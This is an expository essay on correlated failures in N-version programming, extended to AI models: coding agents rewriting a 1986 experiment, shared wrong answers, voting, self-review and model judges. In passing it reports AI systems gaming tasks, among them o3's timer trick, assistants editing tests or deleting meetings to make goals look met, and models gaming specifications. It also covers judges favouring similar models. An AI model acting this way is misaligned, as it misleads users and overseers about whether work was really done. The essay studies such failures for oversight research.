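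Another objection was about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted the whole system as failing whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if the wrong answers differed. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a voter gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red when its programs disagree, but an aircraft about to land needs an answer.

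Knight and Leveson's conclusion still holds despite these criticisms, partly because they claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs and warned that the result might not extend to other applications. The critics were right that careful development can make coincident failures rare. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk describe how 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the program from the NASA project in 2002, using a corrected specification. On 100,000 test inputs, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. Only two pairs failed together, one on 25 inputs and the other on 32, and both pairs included the same badly written program. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 8 joint failures for the first pair and 37 for the second. The first pair therefore failed together about three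 times as often as expected, and the second slightly less often than expected.

### Why separate teams don't guarantee separate failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain why programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that write them never communicate. They consider the population of programs that teams might write from a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on x.

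Take one input and draw two versions at random. The draws are independent, so the chance that both versions fail on this input is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance for an input chosen at random, average θ(x)² over all the inputs the programs will meet in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how much the values spread out, so

P(both fail) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

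The first term is how often two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. A variance is never negative, so the two versions fail together at least that often, and more often unless θ is the same for practically every input. Suppose θ is 2% for half the inputs and 0 for the other half. The mean is 1%, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail on 0.01% of inputs. They actually both fail on half of 2% × 2%, or 0.02%.

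The same thing happens in exams. Two students who have never met are both likely to get the hardest question wrong, and if one of them misses a question, that is a reason to suspect it was hard. Separate teams prevent copying, but they can't make every input equally easy. (The same algebra applies to one assistant's work in two task families, with goals in place of inputs.)

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a cause of higher θ on some inputs that has little to do with how programmers think. Suppose a program should output "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, the error is visible only when all the others are false, because otherwise the answer is "yes" anyway. Two versions receive the same inputs, so even unrelated errors become visible on the same occasions. If the correct answer is "no" on a tenth of inputs, this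 alone makes the versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The interceptor program contains many conditions of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it may be something of a worst case. Some of the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore come from the structure of the problem rather than from similar habits of thought among programmers. But that structure can't fully explain such failures, because the NASA program had little scope for hiding errors in this way and its versions still failed together.

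### Teams that work in different ways

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own θ, and the chance that both versions fail is

P(both fail) = mean θ_A × mean θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

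The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose method A fails 2% of the time on half the inputs and never on the rest, while method B fails 2% of the time on the other half and never on the first. Each method has a failure rate of 1%, but a version from A and a version from B never fail together. The covariance is −0.01%, which cancels the 0.01% rate of joint failure that independence predicts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar conclusion by extending a model of hardware, and shows that deliberate diversity can in theory do better than independence.

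Bishop reports a real case of negatively correlated failures. Two programs for a reactor protection system contained faults in similar functions. One function always gave a 1 when it failed, and the other always gave a 0. Since one of those answers had to be correct, the two functions could never fail together.

It is harder to make teams think differently on purpose. Bishop finds that using different programming languages has little effect on how often versions share faults. If the trouble is an unclear sentence in the specification, teams with different methods still work from that sentence, and their methods help only if they lead the teams to read it differently.

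### A clause that half the teams misread

Suppose a specification contains one ambiguous clause, which affects 2% of inputs. Half of the teams misread it, and the programs have no other faults. Then θ is 50% for the affected inputs and 0 for the others, so the average failure rate is 2% × 50% = 1%. If two versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 1% × 1% = 0.01%. The actual rate is 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5%, fifty times as high. The failure correlation φ is almost 0.5.

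Adding a third version and taking a majority vote doesn't help. On an affected input, the vote fails if at least two versions have misread the clause, which has a probability of 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.5. The vote therefore fails on half of the affected 2%, or 1% of all inputs, the same rate as a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on about 0.03% of inputs.

If most teams misread the clause, voting makes matters worse, because the teams that understood it tend to lose:

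| Share of teams that misread the clause | One version fails | Both of two versions fail, if independent | Both of two versions fail, true rate | Two-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0016% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 0.98% | 1.57% |

Adding more versions only makes the majority's reading more certain to win the vote. If 70% of teams misread the clause, the vote's failure rate rises towards 2% as the number of versions grows. If 20% misread it, the rate falls towards zero. Voting therefore helps only when most teams read the clause as intended.

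These rates are averages over many possible groups of teams, and a real customer gets only one group. A team gets all the affected inputs wrong if it misreads the clause and all of them right if it doesn't. If each team has a 50% chance of misreading the clause, then in eight groups of three, on average, all three teams understand it in one group and all three misread it in another. In the other six, the programs disagree on every affected input, so comparing their outputs would reveal the ambiguity, and the customer could say which reading was right. A voter that outputs only the majority's answer hides this disagreement from the customer.

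In back-to-back testing, engineers look for faults by running several versions of a program on the same inputs during development and investigating any difference in the results. Bishop describes a reactor protection project in which this method found 31 of 33 unique faults. It found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270 in two experiments that counted a fault as found only if a majority vote caught it. He thinks this stricter rule may partly explain the lower shares, because when two of three versions are wrong, the correct one is outvoted and treated as faulty.

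### Does redundancy still pay?

Correlated failures make N-version programming worse than its early supporters hoped, but it could still be worth the money. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that a customer can do better with three ordinary versions and a vote than with a single program that costs as much as all three. Even if the three versions fail together more often than independence predicts, the vote is worthwhile if it beats the best single program that the same money could buy.

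*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives figures that support his case. In the Knight–Leveson data, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and an average group of three with a two-of-three vote failed on 0.0037%, which made the vote about 19 times as reliable. If the versions had been equally good and had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 480, so correlation removed most of the expected benefit. But a 19-fold improvement is still large. A customer who bought one expensive program instead would need it to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to do equally well.

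Littlewood and colleagues accept that redundancy helps on average, but they object to Hatton's further assumption that voting brings a bigger improvement as the individual versions get better. To test it, they imitated better development by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson data. The improvement factor first fell from 19 to 7 after they removed four programs, then climbed unevenly to 92 after they removed fifteen, which broadly fits Hatton's view.

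The NASA data showed the opposite trend. The programs processed sensor readings, and their failure rates depended on how many sensors had broken down. Voting made the system only about twice as reliable in the conditions where single versions were most reliable, but 64 times as reliable in conditions where they failed far more often. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Still, the opposite trends show that nobody can assume redundancy will be the better choice. Someone has to measure how strongly the failures depend on each other, which is difficult when the programs rarely fail.

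Hatton's case is weaker for ambiguous goals, because asking the customer is much cheaper than writing extra versions. In the example where half the teams misread a clause, adding two versions and taking a vote brings no benefit on average, while one question would remove every failure.

### Hard inputs and unclear clauses

Programs can fail on the same input because the input is hard or because a clause in the specification is unclear. The student who forgot that angles of 0 and 180 degrees can both mean a straight line understood what the program was supposed to find out, but made a mistake in geometry. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity or any other defect in the specification. Those faults therefore came from inability rather than misreading. The experiment is good evidence that people working separately get the same hard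 things wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they misread a goal in the same way.

Eckhardt and Lee's θ doesn't distinguish the two causes, since both make it higher for some inputs than for others. A simple way to tell them apart is to explain the clause's intended meaning and let the teams try again. If the failures stop, the clause was unclear; otherwise, the input was hard.

Other experiments bear more directly on misreadings. Bishop reports that in many early projects the specification was the main source of common faults. In the KFK experiment, researchers found 104 faults in three versions of software for shutting down a reactor, and only 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. By then about nine tenths of the other faults had been removed, but only two of the 12 from the specification. This is roughly what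 one would expect, because a test catches a misreading only if its writer read the specification correctly.

The Project on Diverse Software, which had experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, is the clearest case. The three teams wrote programs for a simple reactor protection system, and every fault found by running the programs side by side came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the seven faults occurred in only one version, and the other two in two versions. The teams read the same text but did not usually misread it in the same way. A two-of-three vote would have masked most of the five misreadings that occurred in one version, but not the other two. Seven faults are very few, but they suggest that an unclear clause does not make readers fail together unless something else also draws them to the same wrong reading.

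Programs can share faults even where the specification is clear. In the Hong Kong project, the display was one of the easier parts of the program and its algorithm was clearly specified, but it produced more shared faults than any other part. Thirteen of the 34 teams set the display mode wrongly. Cai and colleagues think that programmers paid the display less attention because it seemed simple and unimportant. Another fault appeared in both the NASA project and the Hong Kong project 17 years later. The program had to reduce each sensor reading to 12 binary digits, and 11 NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left out or mishandled this step. Cai and colleagues attribute such repeated faults partly to misunderstanding of the specification and partly to too little effort.

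Better mathematics or more testing can help with a hard input, but an unclear clause needs an answer from somebody who knows what the customer wants. Later projects set up rules for this: when a team found a problem in the specification, the coordinator sent a correction to every team and checked that they had acted on it. That removes a shared cause of failure if the correction is right, but a wrong correction would give all the teams the same misreading.

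Agreement between programs is weak evidence that they do what the customer intended. When engineers retested the reactor protection programs, they found a common fault in the versions they had regarded as perfect, and traced it to an incorrect acceptance test. Bishop warns that elaborate software diversity may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Where possible, he prefers to put the diversity outside the software, in a protective system that works differently.

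## Does a second AI model, or a second attempt, catch a misreading?

Anyone who doubts an AI assistant's work can run the request again or give it to another model, which costs far less than hiring a second team of programmers. As with N-version programming, this helps only if the second attempt doesn't go wrong in the same places as the first.

### Coding agents write the interceptor program

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program or crashed at once, and only four gave wrong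 output.

On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, partly because one very poor Python program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the expected figure. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about five expected under independence.

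One geometry mistake caused nearly all of them. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

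The specification was ambiguous in two conditions about angles. A program could measure either the angle inside a corner, which is at most 180 degrees, or the angle around the outside. The two methods give the same answers with exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison routine that ignores tiny differences, which makes the answers differ in borderline cases. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, so Ron and colleagues counted the differing answers as failures.

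This ambiguity accounts for very few of the coincident failures. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions and produced 419 of the 429 coincident failures, so at most ten can be due to the ambiguity alone. In their conclusion, Ron and colleagues trace the faults to "a small set of specification weaknesses", and in their abstract they mention places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Their analysis supports "hard" much better than "ambiguous". Naming the right circle in the specification would probably have prevented the main mistake, but only by supplying the geometry. What the customer wanted was already clear, so this experiment, like the original, mostly measures shared inability.

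Voting helped much less than it had with the students' programs, where it made failures about 19 times rarer. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three agent programs, and a majority vote cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The published counts show why voting helped less. They fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 agent programs fail on the same 419 inputs, so any group with two of them fails on all 419. Much of the improvement also comes from outvoting the one very poor program, without which the average would fall only from about 173 to 123.

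Comparing the programs' answers would have caught more than voting did. By the same counts, 5,406 groups contain at least two programs with the shared fault. In 4,590 of these, the third program gives the right answer but is outvoted, and a comparison would show the disagreement. All three programs are wrong together in only the other 816.

Using coding tools from different companies didn't prevent identical failures. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool. OpenAI's Codex was the exception, as none of its 11 accepted programs failed. In this experiment, a customer would have done better using only Codex than mixing several tools, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

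### How often models share a wrong answer

Most other evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, in which researchers can see which wrong answer each model picked. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by the company Hugging Face. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. They actually agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

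More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

Random picking is a weak baseline, however. Test writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, and models that have little else in common may pick the same ones. Accurate models also get most easy questions right, so the questions they still miss may include more with a tempting wrong option and more where the official answer is wrong. This could explain part of the rise with accuracy.

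Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to interpreting a goal because a job description leaves much unsaid. They then compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

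Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for tempting options. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten tests five times each, then paired every answer from one model with every answer from another. They set aside the pairings in which both answers were right. Among the rest, they calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer, and compared it with the share expected by chance:

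expected share = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h

excess = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often two wrong answers to the same question match among the other 36 models. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, at least one is wrong on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, which is a ninth of the questions with an error. If wrong answers match half the time, the two models should give the same wrong answer on an eighteenth of the questions with an error, or 5.6%. An observed share of 20% would give an excess of about 0.15.

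Tieman and Markou examined which pairs of models had a smaller excess of shared wrong answers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare patterns in the text, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for which characters the models used, they found an average excess of 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected. The excess hardly varied with differences in what the answers meant. It was 0.141 at one end of the range and 0.139 at the other.

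Even after the correction, two models may be wrong together more often than predicted simply because some questions are hard for all models. The correction uses each model's average error rate, which doesn't capture differences in difficulty between questions like those in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines how often two models are both wrong with how often they then choose the same wrong answer.

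### A vote among fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so some model had the correct answer on about 43 of the 48 questions that the vote got wrong.

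Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers, which a user with an ambiguous request usually doesn't have.

All 15 models missed the same five questions. Manrique and colleagues describe only one of these as ambiguous, a question about who may not sign contracts with the state. Another depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. A lawyer would have asked to see the resolution, but the test required every model to choose an option. More models would not have helped with that question without the resolution.

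Models can also agree with each other on work that calls for more interpretation. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models label what was going wrong for students in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters settled on. Anyone who saw only the agreement between models would have thought the labels more reliable than they were. The task was difficult for people too, and before discussing their differences, the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did.

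Agreement between models seems to be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. A second model's approval is therefore becoming easier to get. The trend doesn't mean that models share more mistakes, because their agreement with human readers also rose.

### Asking the same model again

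Developers often sample several answers from one model and keep the most common, a method called self-consistency. How well it works depends on whether the errors are random or recur on every attempt. For example, if an assistant has an independent 10% chance of misreading each of 1,000 requests on every attempt, a vote of five attempts leaves about nine misreadings. If it always misreads the same 100 requests, the vote leaves all 100. Running each request once would produce about 100 misreadings in either case, so it would not show which kind of error the assistant makes.

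Most requests probably fall between these extremes. The table below assumes that a request has one intended and one unintended reading, and that the attempts are independent.

| One attempt misreads the request | Vote of three misreads it | Vote of five misreads it | Five attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 91% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 41% |
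| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Voting across attempts makes the result worse when the assistant misreads a request more than half the time, but disagreement between the attempts can still reveal the problem. If the assistant misreads a request 60% of the time, a majority vote of five attempts is wrong about two times in three, but the attempts disagree 91% of the time. An assistant that asked the user whenever its attempts disagreed would usually find out what they meant. It would also ask 41% of the time about requests that it misreads on only one attempt in ten, which some users would find annoying. If it misreads a request the same way on every attempt, the attempts never disagree and it never asks.

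Some models' errors look stable when a question is repeated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 members of a graduate course, who sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models of April 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers to a question agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but about as accurate.

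On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked. Participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across different wordings, although only two or three people tried a typical question. Ding also found that the order of the options caused part of the agreement. In a smaller check, three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, were similarly overconfident.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong answers agree. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate which wrong answers GPT-4.1 preferred. They then simulated independent answers with those preferences and compared them with a held-out run. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. For five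 other models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. A fixed preference for one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement, and further sampling only reveals that preference more clearly. Zhang and colleagues don't identify where the preferences come from.

These errors are in science and mathematics, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for misread requests. Repeated attempts may work better in long agent tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found that more of the error varies between runs.

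Agreement is also more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. In Ding's data, the correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Two faulty calculations seldom reach the same number by chance. This may help explain why *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can pick out correct reasoning better than a model trained to grade the steps. An ambiguous request often has only two or three plausible readings, so several models can easily choose the same unintended one.

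*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* makes a similar distinction between problems whose answers people can check, such as mathematics and programming, and problems whose answers are hard to check. On several question-answering and forecasting tasks with hard-to-check answers, asking many models, or one model many times, usually didn't make the answers more truthful. What a user meant is also generally hard to check without asking the user.

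### Models as judges and reviewers

A model can also judge finished work. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge marked another model's answer as correct when both had made the same mistake, and as wrong when the other model was right and the judge was not. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In the calendar example, a judge that takes "remove the clashes" to mean deleting meetings would approve the deletions and could mark down an assistant that had moved the meetings to free hours.

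Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. To measure how alike two models were, Goel and colleagues gave them the same questions in multiple-choice form and calculated how much more their answers agreed than their accuracy would predict. This measure, CAPA, has the same general form as Tieman and Markou's excess, but it also counts agreement on right answers and uses the probability that a model gives to each option.

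Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, partly because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. For example, one judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% against 41%). The effect was stronger for small judges, and the largest judge in the study was far smaller than today's leading models are thought to be. The results still suggest that a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent.

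Self-checking is the case in which the checker is most similar to the model that did the work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) note in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that developers increasingly build systems in which a model evaluates its own output without any outside check. Ding tested two kinds of self-assessment by GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA Diamond questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.21 with the model's stated confidence and 0.19 with the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

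Self-review should work better for adoption failures than for comprehension failures. When METR asked o3 whether its timer trick matched the user's intention, o3 said it didn't, so a reviewer that asked the same question before accepting the program could have caught the trick. This works only if the model answers honestly. Honesty doesn't help with a comprehension failure, because the reviewing copy misreads the request in the same way and finds that the work matches it.

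Giving a reviewer new information can help more than getting another opinion on the same material. In the payment example, a reviewer that sees only the instruction and the new code will find a competent module for resending payments. A reviewer that also reads the logs, even if it is the same model that wrote the code, can learn that the first payment usually went through. A different model that doesn't read the logs has no better chance of noticing the problem than the first model had.

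### Many models on one task

All these studies compare several models or several attempts on the same task. They show that different versions often fail together on that task, but not that one system fails in similar ways on different tasks. If an assistant edits tests, finding other models that do the same doesn't show whether it would also delete meetings. A mistake that many models share is also weak evidence about the habits of any one of them. The circumcircle error, for example, appeared in programs from several companies, so its cause probably lies in the problem itself or in text that all the models learned from.

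Some of the results concern what carries over from one kind of work to another. In the Colombian study, the models that did best on multiple-choice questions also wrote the most accurate free-text answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is evidence that competence carries over, at least within law, but it does not show whether a particular way of misreading does. Tieman and Markou provide more direct evidence, because they predicted shared errors on ten tests from the patterns in models' answers to unrelated prompts. Whatever makes two models err alike is therefore not confined to one subject. But two models could share one weakness in mathematics and a different one in science, and their errors would still match in both.

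## What evidence would show that one system's failures are shared or independent?

A tester could check whether an assistant's misreadings occur together across tasks by running it many times on a coding task and a matching calendar task, then counting how often it misreads both. But the count can be exactly what independent failures would produce, even when one habit causes every failure.

### One habit, uncorrelated failures

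Suppose a developer trains many assistants in the same way, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. In 20% of the runs, the assistant picks up a habit of making goals look met, and it then misreads half of all coding tasks and half of all calendar tasks. In the other 80%, it never misreads either kind.

On average, an assistant misreads 10% of the tasks in each family. If the misreadings were independent, an assistant picked at random would misread both tasks in a pair 1% of the time. The actual rate is 20% × 50% × 50% = 5%, which gives a failure correlation φ of about 0.44.

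Now suppose a customer has just one of these assistants, and it has the habit. It misreads the coding task half the time and the calendar task half the time. Nothing carries over between runs, so it misreads both in 25% of paired runs (50% × 50%), and φ is zero. An assistant without the habit has no failures to correlate. The failures are therefore uncorrelated within every assistant the developer trained, although one habit causes all of them.

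To see where the correlation went, let a be one system's chance of misreading a coding task and b its chance of misreading a calendar task. Once the system is fixed, its runs are independent, so it misreads both with probability a × b. The average of a × b over all the systems equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how far a and b rise and fall together:

P(both) = mean a × mean b + covariance of a and b across systems

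In the example, the assistants with the habit are 0.4 above average in both families, and the others are 0.1 below. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, and adding 0.1 × 0.1 gives the 5%. This is Littlewood and Miller's formula for teams with different methods, with trained systems in place of inputs. For a customer with one system, a and b are fixed, so the covariance is zero.

One assistant's failures can still correlate across goals, but the customer has to give the same goals to other assistants to find out whether they are simply badly worded.

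### A test on real models

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for failures that occur together in real models. A model's knowledge doesn't change when it takes the same test repeatedly, so its chance of answering a given question correctly is the same on every pass. Missing knowledge therefore can't make two questions go wrong on the same passes and right on the others. If that happens, something else within a pass must affect both questions.

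Ali recorded the answers in a correctness matrix, with a row for each pass, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. Ali then dropped the questions that a model almost always or almost never got right, correlated every remaining pair of columns, and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting table. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one common pattern. If the questions are unrelated, every true eigenvalue is 1. If n questions all correlate with each other at κ, the largest is 1 + (n − 1)κ.

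This method's advantage is that it pools many weak correlations. If every pair among 173 questions has a correlation of only 0.025, the largest true eigenvalue is 5.3. A correlation that small would be undetectable in a single pair, because in 100 passes chance alone moves each measured correlation by about 0.1.

Chance also spreads the measured eigenvalues, up to a limit of about (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. For 173 questions and 100 passes, the limit is 5.36. Ali counted only eigenvalues above this limit as evidence that questions failed together, and compared the largest one with simulations of independent answers.

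In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, no eigenvalue exceeded the limit. Ali then gave all the questions in a pass the same seed, and the largest eigenvalue for the model Qwen2.5-7B rose to 10.0, above the limit of 2.7. Every question in a pass now got the same random numbers, so a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it throughout the pass. The model then got the questions whose answer was B right together and got others wrong. This hardly affected the total score per pass, because the gains and losses cancelled.

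Sharing a prompt had a similar effect. Ali put the same five worked examples before every question in a pass and changed them between passes. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the examples, and its largest eigenvalue reached 11.3, above the limit of 6.9. In both cases, the test setup caused the questions to fail together.

Ali also compared 24 models on 500 questions, using one row of data per model. Better models get more questions right, which makes results on all the questions correlate, so Ali compared the results with simulations in which models differed in a single skill. The second-largest eigenvalue, at 49.9, was still larger than these simulations produced. Most of the excess came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies and so seemed to know the answers to questions whose right answer was A.

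To separate letter preference from knowledge, Ali put the right answer at each of the four letters in turn. The pattern depended on the letter rather than the question. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The remaining excess was borderline and disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates.

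An assistant can prefer one reading of a goal, much as Llama-3.2-1B preferred A. If it always takes the quickest reading, it will seem to understand every user who means that. A tester can check for this by including goals where the quick reading is correct, such as "remove the clashes" for a calendar full of duplicate entries that should be deleted.

Ali's models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in the repeated runs, and they answered multiple-choice and mathematics questions. The test was also poor at detecting small clusters. In simulations where nine questions shared a moderate common factor, it detected the cluster only 11% to 23% of the time, so it would probably miss a habit that affected only a few goals. Even if the test were more sensitive, the 12 negative results wouldn't be evidence against shared habits, because a fixed habit produces no correlation between repeated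 runs, as the example of the 20% shows.

### Which evidence counts for most

The strongest evidence that one habit causes a system's misreadings in two families of tasks would be an internal cause that testers can switch off, stopping both kinds of misreading. The next strongest is an experiment that changes the system's behaviour on one task and measures its behaviour on another. Comparing the system's profile of failures with those of other systems provides weaker evidence, and finding that the two kinds of misreading occur together across many systems provides the weakest.

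Co-occurrence means that systems that misread coding goals also tend to misread calendar goals. Measuring this covariance requires comparing different systems, because repeated runs on one system cannot reveal it. Versions that differ only in their training seed are especially useful because they are usually about equally capable. In an early example, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then trained 20 versions of each copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, in which sentences were altered to expose reliance on shortcuts.

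Most of these weaknesses were not strongly correlated. Scores on two sets of misspelled sentences correlated at 0.8, but scores on HANS, which catches models relying on words that both sentences share, correlated at no more than 0.2 with any other stress test. BERT had several separate weaknesses, even though all the tests drew on the same competence. However, BERT was tiny by today's standards and could not carry out requests such as tidying a calendar.

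Larger models are expensive to train repeatedly. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 training runs of models with at most 410 million adjustable values. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but on two tests the agreement between individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So different seeds can provide the variation this kind of evidence needs. But even a strong correlation would describe the training method, not a particular assistant. In the example of the 20%, φ is 0.44 across the developer's assistants, but four out of five customers have an assistant without the habit.

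A profile describes one system. If an assistant misreads more goals than its competitors do in both coding and calendar work, and only when a goal has a visible sign of success that the assistant can fake, then one habit is a plausible cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published the closest thing to a set of profiles, reporting how often each model gamed its specifications in eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often overall and two Claude models least often, but the ranking of the settings varied between models. In most settings, at least one model had a low rate, which suggests that the specifications weren't too unclear to follow.

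Those profiles can't show recurrence, however, because every setting has its own temptation, such as a sales quota or a customer's rating. If a model does badly in sales, the cause could be the work or the temptation. The sales results also come from 100 runs of the same prompt, so they measure behaviour on that prompt precisely but are weak evidence about sales work in general.

An intervention tests more directly for a shared cause. A developer could train an assistant to stop editing tests, then check whether it also deletes fewer meetings. The developer would need to compare it with a second copy given the same amount of ordinary programming practice, in case any extra training has this effect. Removing a habit is more informative than adding one. If training an assistant to edit tests also makes it delete meetings, that shows the two habits can become linked, but an assistant that already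 had both might have learned them separately.

Such training can also damage a model in other ways. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow sets of bad examples. The version trained to exploit scoring rules lost 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test, and the version trained to write insecure code lost 16. A model that has become worse at everything will make more mistakes with calendars too, even if no shared habit causes them. The insecure-code version also described itself in five incompatible ways when asked 20 times who it was, whereas the original always took the same position.

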